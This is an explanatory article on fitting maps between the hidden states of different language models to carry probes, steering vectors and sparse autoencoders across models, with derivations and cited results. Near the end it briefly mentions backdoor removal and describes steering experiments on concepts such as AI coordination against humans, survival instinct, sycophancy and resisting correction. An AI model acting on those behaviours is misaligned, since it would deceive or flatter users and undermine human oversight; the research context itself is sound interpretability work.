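# Learned maps between the hidden states of different language models

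## What it means to map one model's activations onto another's

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next piece of text. Researchers have found directions in these activations that correspond to recognizable things, such as the language of a passage, and they use these directions to monitor a model or change what it writes. A direction found in one model can't be used directly in another, because separately trained models represent information in different coordinates. A learned map is one way around this. Researchers run the same texts through both models, record the activations, and fit a function that predicts one model's activations from the other's. If the function is good enough, they can use it to adapt a tool built for the first model (the source) to work in the second (the target).

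### Hidden states and the tools built on them

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer then adds something to that vector. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, write this as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

where $h_l$ is the token's vector at layer $l$ and $F_l$ is what the layer computes from it. The vector a model holds for one token after a given layer is the hidden state, or activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. Its width, meaning the number of entries in the vector, goes from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

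A probe is a direction in this space used to detect a concept. Its dot product with a hidden state, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, is a score for whether the concept is present. A probe for French would give high scores to the tokens of a French sentence and low scores to those of an English one.

A steering vector is added to a model's hidden states while it runs to change its output. Bello and colleagues gave Gemma-9B a prompt that it continued with "you're going to have a new religion". With a steering vector for dogs added, the continuation became "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" The vector came from a smaller model, Gemma-2B, and a learned map converted it for use in Gemma-9B. Such vectors are often computed as a mean difference, which is the average hidden state on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. To make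 a vector that switches the language of a reply, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) takes 100 sentence pairs from a translated corpus and subtracts the average hidden state over the English tokens from the average over the tokens of the other language.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a very large set of directions at once, called features, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. One feature might be active on tokens that name animals and zero on nearly all others. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, a small model. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to transfer a trained one to another model.

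### Why the coordinates differ

Rotating a trained model's residual stream turns every hidden state into a different list of numbers. If the matrices each layer uses to read from and write to the stream are rotated to match, the model still produces the same text. Elhage and colleagues pointed this out in 2021, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested it on a model of 200 million parameters in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They first altered the model's normalization (the step that rescales a hidden state before a layer reads it) so that rotation would not affect it. The prediction error was about 3.02 nats, and random rotations changed it by much less than a change of random seed did. The task of predicting text therefore does not favor one set of coordinates over its rotations, and the set a model ends up with depends on accidents such as its random initial weights.

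In practice the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. The same experiments set out to explain why a few coordinates in large models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Such outliers would be very unlikely if the coordinates were randomly rotated. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the size of its updates separately for each weight. A later forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In a model of 12 million parameters, the special coordinates disappeared when the model was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

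Many open models also multiply each coordinate by its own gain during normalization, which restricts the freedom further. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that for such models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, the only rotations and reflections compatible with the stored weights are those that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. For example, coordinate 17 in one copy may be minus coordinate 203 in another. Folding the gains into the next layer's weights, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does, makes full rotation possible again.

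A usable map between separately trained models has to mix coordinates, so that each number on the target side is a weighted sum of many numbers on the source side. Sweeney tested whether such models are reordered copies of each other by matching each coordinate in one model to a single coordinate in the other, using Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 and two versions of TinyLlama. This matching predicted hidden states on new text less accurately than always guessing the average, and only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the coordinates had stable partners.

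Hidden states can also differ in width between models. A probe with 2,000 entries has no dot product with a hidden state of 4,000 entries, and no rotation maps one space onto the other. Tokenizers, the programs that split the text, differ between model families too. One may keep a long word whole while another splits it into three pieces, so the same sentence can yield nine hidden states in one model and twelve in the other.

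### Getting pairs of hidden states

Two models can share inputs, so researchers run the same texts, called anchor texts, through both and pair the hidden states that each text produces. Several thousand such pairs make two tables with matching rows, one table per model. Fitting a map means finding the function that best predicts the rows of the second table from the rows of the first.

If both models use the same tokenizer, every token supplies a pair of hidden states, one from each model. A thousand texts of 100 tokens each give 100,000 pairs, although neighboring tokens in a text are similar, which makes them less useful than the same number of unrelated ones. If the tokenizers differ, the tokens no longer line up, and the simplest solution is to take one vector per text. This can be the average over all the tokens (pooling) or the hidden state of the last token, which is the only one that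 can draw on the whole text in a model that reads from left to right. Either choice sharply reduces the number of pairs. Pooling also blurs whatever is specific to single words, while the last token's state depends a good deal on how the text ends.

Layers also need matching, because models differ in depth and layer 10 of one need not correspond to layer 10 of another. One can pair layers at the same relative depth or measure how well their hidden states correlate. Chen and colleagues chose a layer in the smaller model and looked for the layer in the larger one whose hidden states correlated with it best, using SVCCA, which compares two sets of vectors along their most strongly correlated directions. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B.

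### From bilingual dictionaries to stitched networks

The idea is older than large language models. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) trained separate word embeddings for English and Spanish. Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, based on the words that appear near it in text. They noticed that the vectors for numbers and animals were arranged similarly in both languages. So they translated the 5,000 most frequent English words into Spanish with Google Translate and fitted a matrix that sends each English vector close to its Spanish counterpart. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by the matrix and looked up the Spanish words with the nearest vectors.

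On the next 1,000 words by frequency, with embeddings trained on billions of words, the top candidate was correct 53 percent of the time, and the correct word was among the top five 75 percent of the time. Synonyms counted as errors, so the first figure understates the map's accuracy. The "almost 90%" in the paper's abstract applies only to the words, about half of the total, whose mapped vectors landed close to a Spanish word. For rarer words, ranked between 15,000 and 19,000, top-five accuracy was still around 60 percent with the same 5,000 training pairs, but it fell to 25 percent when the embeddings came from a much smaller corpus, so a good map could not make up for poor embeddings. The two spaces did not need the same number of dimensions. In a smaller experiment, 800 for English and 200 for Spanish worked best.

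In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) split two image classifiers and joined the lower part of one to the upper part of the other with a trained linear layer, which they called a stitching layer. Without that layer, the hybrid misclassified over 99 percent of images, compared with 43 percent for the intact network. With it, the error was 43 percent when the cut came after the first convolutional layer and 50 percent after the fifth. When the lower part came from a network trained to recognize places instead of objects, the error at the fifth layer reached 65 percent. Early layers were nearly interchangeable, but later layers depended more on the task each network was trained for.

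Researchers soon used stitching to test whether networks converge on the same internal solution. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) compares an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks have similar internal representations, with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which each network's representations are different. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights could be stitched at any layer with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error, which supports the first scenario. The map must be simple for this test to work, because a powerful enough map could learn the task by itself, and its success would then not be evidence about the network below it. When Bansal and colleagues stitched in an untrained network as a check, the error was high, especially at late layers. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning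 Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) also reports nearly full accuracy with affine stitching, where the map is a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset.

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could feed a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. This would be odd if the stitch reproduced the earlier layer's normal output, and they suspect that it instead produces some other input that happens to give the right answers. Stitches trained only on the final answer are the most prone to this. A map trained to reproduce the target's own hidden states is less prone to it, but may be accurate on features that matter little for the answer. In related experiments by Lenc and Vedaldi, which used maps that undo an image flip, the map that reconstructed the deeper layers best did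 not classify best.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoided fitting a map. They observed that retraining a network changes its coordinates but roughly preserves the angles between its vectors, so they described each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference items, called anchors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For about 20,000 English words in two separately trained sets of embeddings, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in coordinates relative to 300 random anchors. However, any model that takes relative coordinates as input must have been trained on them, so the method doesn't work with existing probes and classifiers.

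Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, removed that restriction by using the anchors to fit a map directly from one space to the other. They used about as many anchors as the space had dimensions and padded the narrower space with zeros where widths differed. In their text experiments, they represented each text as one vector from an encoder such as BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT and passed it to a classifier built for a different encoder. On TREC, a dataset of questions classified by type, a classifier scored 0.87 with its own encoder, 0.20 with another encoder's raw vectors, and 0.82 after an affine map. A Procrustes map, which can only rotate and reflect, reached 0.79, so rotation and reflection accounted for most of the difference between the encoders that this task could detect. A classifier needs only enough information to sort a text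 into a handful of types, so these experiments did not test whether a mapped steering vector would work inside a model that goes on computing through many further layers.

### Two hypotheses behind the work

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Affine maps depend on it because they send directions to directions. A concept that is a direction in the source model therefore has at least a candidate direction in the target, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated form may give the map nothing simple to transfer. Chen and colleagues rely on the hypothesis but think its strongest form, that every feature is a direction, is unlikely. The success of probes and steering vectors supports only the weaker claim that many features are directions.

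The other hypothesis is that models converge as they improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that better networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, even across images and text, and conjecture that they are heading toward a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that there is no agreement on what models converge to.

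Others doubt the measurements. Gröger and colleagues, as summarized in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), compared similarity scores with chance scores obtained by shuffling the pairing of inputs. After this correction, larger models still shared more nearest neighbors, but the growth in overall geometric similarity with model size largely vanished. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when it is applied to the best score over many layers, which leaves open whether overall similarity grows with size. Shared architecture is another confound. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, on a standard scale where 1 means the same geometry.

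Much of this dispute does not need to be settled to transfer probes and vectors between models. Shared nearest neighbors do not guarantee a good affine map, because two spaces can have the same neighborhoods but differ in their large-scale shape. Equal distances are not necessary, because an affine map can stretch and shrink distances. It also does not matter whether similarity grows with model size, as long as the two models being mapped are similar enough. Bello and colleagues therefore state a narrower hypothesis, that an affine map exists between models that share a tokenizer and training data.

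### What to ask of a transfer experiment

One can test the narrower claim by fitting a map and using it, and three questions decide how much a success is worth.

If researchers fit a map on anchor texts full of the concept they want to transfer, the map may learn little besides that concept, and they might have been able to use the same texts to build a probe directly in the target model. Success with neutral text, chosen without regard to the concept, is much stronger evidence that the map generalizes.

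The requirements for a map depend on what it transfers. A probe only has to rank hidden states correctly, a steering vector has to change behavior without degrading the text, and a translated hidden state has to stand in for everything the target model would have computed up to that layer.

Maiorca and colleagues compared their results with a floor, the raw vectors without a map, and a ceiling, the classifier with its own encoder. For language models, the corresponding ceiling is the native direction, a probe or steering vector built from the target model's own hidden states. Random vectors of the same length are a useful floor for steering, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the model's output.

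## How the maps are fitted and what they can carry

Let $h_A$ be the source model's hidden state for some input and $h_B$ the target model's hidden state for the same input. An affine map predicts one from the other:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

The matrix $M$ has one row for each coordinate of the target and one column for each coordinate of the source, and $b$ is a constant vector. $M$ and $b$ can be fitted to the same anchor texts in several ways, based on different assumptions about how the two models are related. The resulting maps differ most along directions in which the anchor texts hardly vary.

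To check a map, researchers set some texts aside, fit on the rest, and compute the share of the target's variance that the map predicts on the texts they set aside:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h_B - (M h_A + b)\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h_B - \bar h_B\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h_B$ is the average hidden state of the target. A held-out $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the map does no better than always guessing the average. High-variance directions dominate this score. If a concept lies along a direction with 0.1 percent of the target's variance, a map can lose it completely while $R^2$ falls by only 0.001.

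### Least squares and ridge regression

Ordinary least squares picks the $M$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of squared errors over the anchor texts. The solution has a closed form. Subtract the average from the hidden states of each model, and then compute

$$C_{BA} = \sum h_B h_A^\top, \qquad C_{AA} = \sum h_A h_A^\top, \qquad M = C_{BA}\, C_{AA}^{-1}$$

with $b = \bar h_B - M \bar h_A$. The table $C_{BA}$ records how each target coordinate varies with each source coordinate. Multiplying by the inverse of $C_{AA}$ corrects for source coordinates that vary together, which would otherwise count twice.

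Least squares assumes only that an affine map describes the relation well. Each row of $M$ is a separate regression for one target coordinate, so a few target coordinates with very large values do not distort the fit of the others. The weak point of the method is that it inverts $C_{AA}$. If the anchor texts barely vary along some source direction, $C_{AA}$ is close to zero there, so its inverse is very large and the map amplifies noise in that direction.

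Bello and colleagues define their objective using the length of the error instead of its square. A token whose error is ten times larger then counts ten times as much instead of a hundred times, which limits the influence of odd tokens. This version has no closed-form solution, so fitting the map requires gradient descent. Chen and colleagues kept the squared error but also used gradient descent, because they fitted the forward and reverse maps together with a penalty for failing to invert each other.

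Ridge regression adds a cost for large coefficients. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use it to map between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They minimize

$$\sum \lVert h_B - M h_A - b\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. They choose the strength $\alpha$ by testing several values on neutral texts left out of the fit. The solution is the least-squares formula with $\alpha$ added to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting:

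$$M = C_{BA}\,(C_{AA} + \alpha I)^{-1}$$

Ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient for each principal direction of the source's hidden states by $s/(s+\alpha)$, where $s$ is the sum of the squared values along that direction in the anchor texts. With $\alpha = 100$, a direction with $s = 10{,}000$ keeps 99 percent of its coefficient, one with $s = 100$ keeps half, and one with $s = 1$ keeps 1 percent. This shrinkage is based on the assumption that small coefficients are more plausible than large ones unless the data show otherwise.

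This is sensible for prediction, but it distorts transferred vectors. Suppose a steering vector has equal parts along the directions with $s = 10{,}000$ and $s = 1$. Ridge makes the ratio of the first part to the second 100 times what it would be under least squares. The transferred vector is shorter and also turned toward the directions that vary most across the anchor texts. Restoring its length does not correct its direction.

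The right $\alpha$ also depends on the scale of the source model's hidden states. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker use, a typical hidden state has a norm of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a penalty that is strong for Llama would be negligible for Gemma.

### Rotations and low-rank maps

A Procrustes map restricts $M$ to rotations and reflections. The assumption is that the two models arrange their hidden states in the same shape and differ only in how that shape is turned. When the widths are equal, a rotation $Q$ leaves all lengths unchanged, so the squared error depends on $Q$ only through the total dot product between the mapped states and the true ones. The singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, gives the $Q$ that makes this total largest:

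$$C_{BA} = U S V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top$$

The formula keeps the two rotations and throws away the stretch $S$.

When the widths differ, no rotation exists, but the same formula still gives a usable matrix, which Sadeghi and Becker use. If the target is wider, $Q$ places the source space inside the target space without changing any angle. If the target is narrower, $Q$ drops some source directions and keeps the angles among the rest. $Q$ has no scale factor in either case, so it would be useless for translating whole hidden states between Llama, whose states have length 10, and Gemma, whose states have length 40,000. Sadeghi and Becker used it only to transfer probes and compare directions, for which length does not matter.

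The restriction can help even when the models' features don't strictly satisfy it. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) fitted a matrix relating the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B to the internal features of an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It then used the matrix to find the Llama feature for a given concept, and scored the result by the average of one divided by the correct feature's rank, so a score of 1 means the correct feature always came first. With 1,000 anchor texts, Procrustes scored 0.36 and least squares 0.06. With 10,000 texts, both scored 0.85. With 500,000, Procrustes scored 0.97 and least squares 0.03.

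Overfitting usually weakens with more data, so it is a poor explanation for a fall in score between 100,000 and 500,000 texts. The cause may be that Puri and colleagues scored each row of the matrix by its cosine similarity to the concept, not by how well it predicted activations. Regression can give large opposite weights to features that usually occur together, and the resulting rows may predict well without resembling the concepts they stand for. Procrustes restricts the matrix to rotations, which cannot contain such weights. The result therefore shows that Procrustes was better for looking up features, but not which map predicted Llama's activations more accurately.

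A low-rank map assumes that the two models share only a limited number of directions. Its matrix passes every hidden state through a bottleneck of $r$ numbers:

$$M = P R$$

where $R$ turns the source state into $r$ numbers and $P$ turns these into a target state. The best such map under squared error also has a closed form, which statisticians call reduced-rank regression. Fit the least-squares map, apply it to all the anchor texts, find the $r$ directions along which the predicted target states vary most, and discard everything outside them. Here the scale of the target's coordinates does matter, because a few outlier coordinates can claim places among the $r$ directions without carrying much of interest.

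The sizes of the two models' hidden states can limit a map's rank even when no one chooses a low rank. Hidden states have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so an affine map from the smaller model to the larger one can cover at most 2,304 independent directions. A random steering vector in the larger model would have about 64 percent of its squared length in the subspace those directions span. Real concepts are not random directions, and those that both models represent may lie mostly in that subspace, but the map cannot produce anything that the larger model represents outside it.

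### How many pairs a map needs

The matrix that maps a source of width 4,096 to a target of width 3,584 has $4{,}096 \times 3{,}584 = 14{,}680{,}064$ unknown entries. Each pair of hidden states supplies 3,584 equations, one for each target coordinate, so 4,096 pairs supply as many equations as there are unknowns. If the source states in those pairs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the pairs determine the matrix. The offset $b$ adds 3,584 unknowns and requires one more pair.

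Restricting the map to a low rank reduces the number of unknowns. A matrix of rank $r$ has $r(d_A + d_B - r)$ degrees of freedom, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two widths. For rank 100 this is $100 \times 7{,}580 = 758{,}000$, about a twentieth of the full number. Each pair gives 3,584 equations, which suggests that 212 pairs would be enough.

A linear map that can reach only 100 target directions still takes 4,096 pairs to fit, as many as an unrestricted map. The first hundred or so pairs are enough to identify those directions. Every later target state must be a combination of them, so only 100 of each later pair's 3,584 equations are new. The fit must still find the 100 weighted sums of source coordinates that the map computes. Each sum has 4,096 unknown weights, and each pair gives one new equation per sum, so finding them all takes 4,096 pairs.

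In general, if no anchor text moves the source state along some direction, the data contain no information about where the map should send that direction, so a restriction on the map can only supply a default.

| Map from width 4,096 to width 3,584 | Degrees of freedom in the matrix | Where it sends a direction absent from the anchor texts |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, taking the smallest matrix that fits | 14,680,064 | to zero |
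| Ridge | 14,680,064, with a penalty on their size | to zero |
| Procrustes | 8,255,744 | to an arbitrary unused target direction, or to zero |
| Rank 100, built from the smallest least-squares matrix | 758,000 | to zero |

These counts assume that an exact affine relation exists. Real models follow one only roughly, and with exactly 4,096 pairs least squares would reproduce every deviation as if it were part of the pattern. For independent pairs with normally distributed hidden states, there is a standard formula for the cost. If the best possible affine map leaves an error of $\sigma^2$, a map fitted on $n$ pairs has an expected error on new texts of

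$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{d_A}{n - d_A - 1}\right)$$

Suppose the source width is 4,096 and the best possible map would reach an $R^2$ of 0.70. With 8,192 pairs, twice the source width, the unexplained share doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 and the held-out $R^2$ is 0.40. With 40,960 pairs, ten times the width, it is 0.67. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts with one pair per text. At a source width of 4,096, that would give 0.56 without a penalty, so there was room for ridge to help. Their texts were also less varied than 12,800 separate sentences would be, because they were 6,400 sentences, each used once in full and once cut to its first half.

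Using one pair per token gives much more data. Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens, more than 4,000 for each coordinate of Gemma-2-2B. Even if neighboring tokens are so similar that only one in a hundred adds new information, the random error in the average direction is still small.

A map that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate along the direction that matters. Hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and the map's random error along a direction falls as the variance there or the number of pairs increases. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many pairs for the same accuracy. Even a large amount of neutral text can therefore leave the map poorly determined for a particular concept. Chen and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own results, where steering vectors for following formatting instructions transferred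 worse than those for switching language. They had computed the formatting vectors at the end of chat-formatted prompts, whose special formatting tokens did not occur in the anchor texts.

### Fitting a map with no pairs

Some methods use no pairs, only a collection of vectors from each model with no record of which vectors belong to the same text. Puri and colleagues mention one such method, from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha and colleagues, 2025), which translates between text embeddings, the single vectors that encoder models produce to represent whole texts. It trains the maps with a cycle-consistency loss, which measures how far a vector ends up from its starting point after being mapped to the other space and back. Puri and colleagues say this training takes a lot of compute.

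Cycle consistency cannot determine a map by itself, because any invertible map followed by its inverse returns every vector to its starting point, even if the map sends texts about cooking to texts about law. A further condition has to tie the translated vectors to the target space, such as requiring them to have the same distribution as real target vectors. Matching the averages is easy. Matching the covariances, meaning the amount of spread in every direction, rules out more maps but still leaves a rotation undetermined, with about 8.4 million degrees of freedom if both spaces have 4,096 dimensions. Only finer features of the two distributions, such as clusters of unequal size or lopsided tails, can determine that rotation. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, which its average and covariance describe completely, no amount of unpaired data could determine it.

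A method that works on text embeddings may not work on a language model's hidden states. Developers usually train encoders to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, which pushes different encoders toward similar clusters. Language model training does not directly reward this. Hidden states also have outlier coordinates, which could dominate a comparison of overall shape.

Unpaired methods are also less necessary with language models, because anyone who can run both models can produce as many pairs as they like. They are useful when someone has stored vectors from a model but can't run it.

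### Steering vectors go forward and probes go back

Multiplying a steering vector from the source model by the map $M$ gives a vector that can be used in the target model, but this is the wrong way to transfer a probe.

A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, which changes the source state from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. The corresponding change in the target is the difference between the two mapped states:

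$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M\delta$$

The offset cancels, so the transferred steering vector is $M\delta$. Chen and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Becker, use this rule and then rescale the result, because the useful length of a steering vector depends on the target model.

Bello and colleagues write the transferred vector as $M\delta + b$ instead, which adds the same constant vector to every steering vector, whatever its concept. Opposite displacements also stop being opposite, since $\delta$ becomes $M\delta + b$ and $-\delta$ becomes $-M\delta + b$. The difference is slight if $b$ is short compared with $M\delta$, but nothing guarantees that. The offset does not belong there, because when $\delta$ is a difference between two averages, mapping each average and then subtracting cancels $b$ and leaves $M\delta$.

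A probe $w$ is a rule for giving a hidden state a score, $w^\top h_A$. To use it in the target, one needs a vector whose dot product with $h_B$ gives the same score. This calls for a map in the other direction, from target to source:

$$h_A \approx N h_B + c$$

Substituting this into the score gives

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

The transferred probe is therefore $N^\top w$, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. The constant $w^\top c$ shifts all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking of texts, but anyone who uses a fixed threshold, such as flagging every text that scores above 3, has to keep it. Chen and colleagues describe the same operation as mapping the target's hidden state back into the source space and applying the original probe there, which gives the same score.

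Two coordinates are enough to see both rules at work. Suppose the target stores the same information as the source, but with the first coordinate doubled and the second halved:

$$h_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} h_A$$

The reverse map halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, so the probe $(1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 2)$. The original probe scores the source state $(3, 4)$ as 7. In the target this state is $(6, 2)$, and the new probe gives the same score, $0.5 \times 6 + 2 \times 2 = 7$. Multiplying the probe by the forward matrix would have given $(2, 0.5)$ and a score of 13. This error can change how states are ranked as well as their scores. The source state $(1, 7)$ has a higher true score than the first state, 8, but in the target it is $(2, 3.5)$, which the wrongly transferred probe scores lower, at 5.75.

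The steering vector $(1, 1)$ moves the source state from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, 5)$. The corresponding target states are $(6, 2)$ and $(8, 2.5)$, so the target displacement is $(2, 0.5)$, as the forward matrix gives. Using the probe rule by mistake would add $(0.5, 2)$ instead, which corresponds to a source displacement of $(0.25, 4)$. This moves the state almost entirely along the second coordinate, though the original vector moved both coordinates equally.

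Using the correct rule for each vector also preserves the steering vector's effect on the probe's score. In the source, adding the steering vector $(1, 1)$ raises the score of the probe $(1, 1)$ by 2. In the target, adding $(2, 0.5)$ raises the score of $(0.5, 2)$ by $1 + 1 = 2$. If both vectors are mapped with the forward matrix, the score rises by 4.25 instead.

The rules coincide when the map is a rotation. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so transposing the inverse gives back the original matrix, and a probe and a steering vector that are equal in the source stay equal in the target. The same holds for Procrustes maps between spaces of unequal width, if one uses $Q$ in one direction and $Q^\top$ in the other, as Sadeghi and Becker do. The more unequally a map stretches different directions, the further the rules diverge. In the example, the forward matrix stretches one coordinate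 four times as much as the other, so the ratio between the transferred vector's two entries differs by a factor of 16 between the rules. Maps between real models also stretch directions unequally: when Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes lost most of their accuracy.

Procrustes is a compromise between the rules. If the source states in the example vary equally in all directions, the best rotation leaves $(1, 1)$ unchanged. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with both the correct probe and the correct steering vector, which have a similarity of only 0.47 with each other. A Procrustes map is never exactly right when the true map stretches, but using one avoids the larger error of choosing the wrong rule.

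### What the rules imply for real directions

The same vector can serve as a probe or as a steering vector, and which rule applies depends on how it is used. A mean difference is mapped forward if it will be added to hidden states, and back if its dot product with hidden states will be used to detect the concept.

The directions that researchers would build natively in the target follow the same pattern. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference in the source and $\Sigma$ the covariance of hidden states within each class, which describes how much texts with the concept, or texts without it, vary among themselves. A standard closed-form probe, the Fisher discriminant, is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$. It reduces the weight of directions along which texts of the same class differ a lot. Now suppose that an invertible matrix $M$ relates the two models exactly. The target's own mean difference is then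 $M\Delta\mu$ and its covariance is $M\Sigma M^\top$, so its own Fisher discriminant is

$$(M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1} M \Delta\mu = (M^{-1})^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

This is the source model's discriminant, carried over by the probe rule. If the map were exact, each rule would reproduce the native direction, so if a carried direction falls short of the native one in practice, the cause must be error in the map or a real difference between the models.

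With real data, the reverse map $N$ is not the inverse of $M$, even when the widths are equal. If one coordinate in each model has variance 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, least squares predicts the target as 0.8 times the source and the source as 0.8 times the target. Inverting the forward map would give 1.25 instead, which overstates how much the target reveals about the source. With thousands of coordinates, some directions have correlations close to zero, and the inverse would multiply those directions by huge factors. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit the reverse map separately.

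When a reverse map $N$ is fitted separately by least squares or ridge, the transferred probe $N^\top w$ is exactly the vector one would get by scoring the neutral texts with the source probe and training a linear regression on the target's hidden states to predict those scores. A single probe can therefore be transferred without fitting the whole matrix. With a target of width 3,584, the regression has 3,584 weights instead of 14.7 million. Each pair now supplies only one equation, so the minimum number of pairs is still the width of the model one predicts from. How well this works depends on whether the neutral texts vary enough in the concept for the scores to be informative.

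Transferring a sparse autoencoder requires both the probe rule and the steering rule. Each feature has a detecting direction, whose dot product with the hidden state determines how active the feature is, and a writing direction, which the autoencoder adds to its output in proportion to that activity. Chen and colleagues transferred autoencoders by mapping the target's hidden state into the source, running the source's autoencoder there, and mapping the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps can be combined into a single new autoencoder for the target. The probe rule converts the original detecting directions into the new ones, and the steering rule converts the writing directions.

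The offsets do not cancel here. A feature becomes active only when its score passes a threshold, so the constant $w^\top c$, which a ranking could ignore, can change whether the feature is active. The autoencoder also has to reconstruct complete hidden states, which requires $b$ to place them in the right part of the target space.

### Autoencoder maps

A map does not have to be affine. An autoencoder map compresses the source state into an intermediate code and expands the code into a target state, with a nonlinear step in between. In a simple form it minimizes

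$$\sum \lVert h_B - D\,\phi(E h_A + e) - d \rVert^2$$

where $E$ and $D$ are matrices, $e$ and $d$ are offsets, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero. There is no closed-form solution, so training uses gradient descent. Such a map can follow curved relations that every affine map misses. In exchange, a displacement no longer has a single image. The change in the target depends on the state to which one adds the steering vector, so neither transfer rule gives a fixed vector that works everywhere. The extra freedom also makes it easier for the map to fit peculiarities of the anchor texts.

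Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder to transfer steering vectors, trained it on the same data from which they derived the vectors, and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. This account relies on the description by Bello and colleagues, not on the original paper. One possible use of such transfers is to remove a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model to appear only after a secret trigger. Bello and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Sadeghi and Becker did not test backdoors, so their experiments provide no independent evidence on whether backdoor removal transfers between models.

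## Steering vectors carried between Llama and Qwen models

A steering vector can transfer well through a map fitted on the same texts that define the vector, even if the map has captured nothing general about the two models. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted some maps on a concept's own texts and others on a different concept's texts. With the concept's own texts, transferred vectors worked as well as vectors computed in the target model itself, but the fitting method almost guarantees this. With another concept's texts, the vectors kept most of their effect on multiple-choice answers but lost about half or more of it on most measures of the text the models wrote.

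### Models, concepts and measurements

The experiments used the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Hidden states have 3,584 entries in the Qwen model and 4,096 in the two Llama models. Each model served as source and as target for the other two, which gives six ordered pairs. Each concept had a set of contrasting texts, and the experiments used one hidden state from each text, taken at its last token.

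For seven concepts, each contrast is a question with two possible answers, one of which shows the concept. The concepts are AI coordination (siding with other AI systems over humans), corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring short-term gains), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The steering vector is the mean difference. Huang and colleagues added it without rescaling at a single layer (13 in both Llama models, 18 in Qwen2). On 50 held-out questions per concept, they measured the probability the model assigned to the answer showing the concept. They also had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly free-form answers showed the concept, from 0 to 10.

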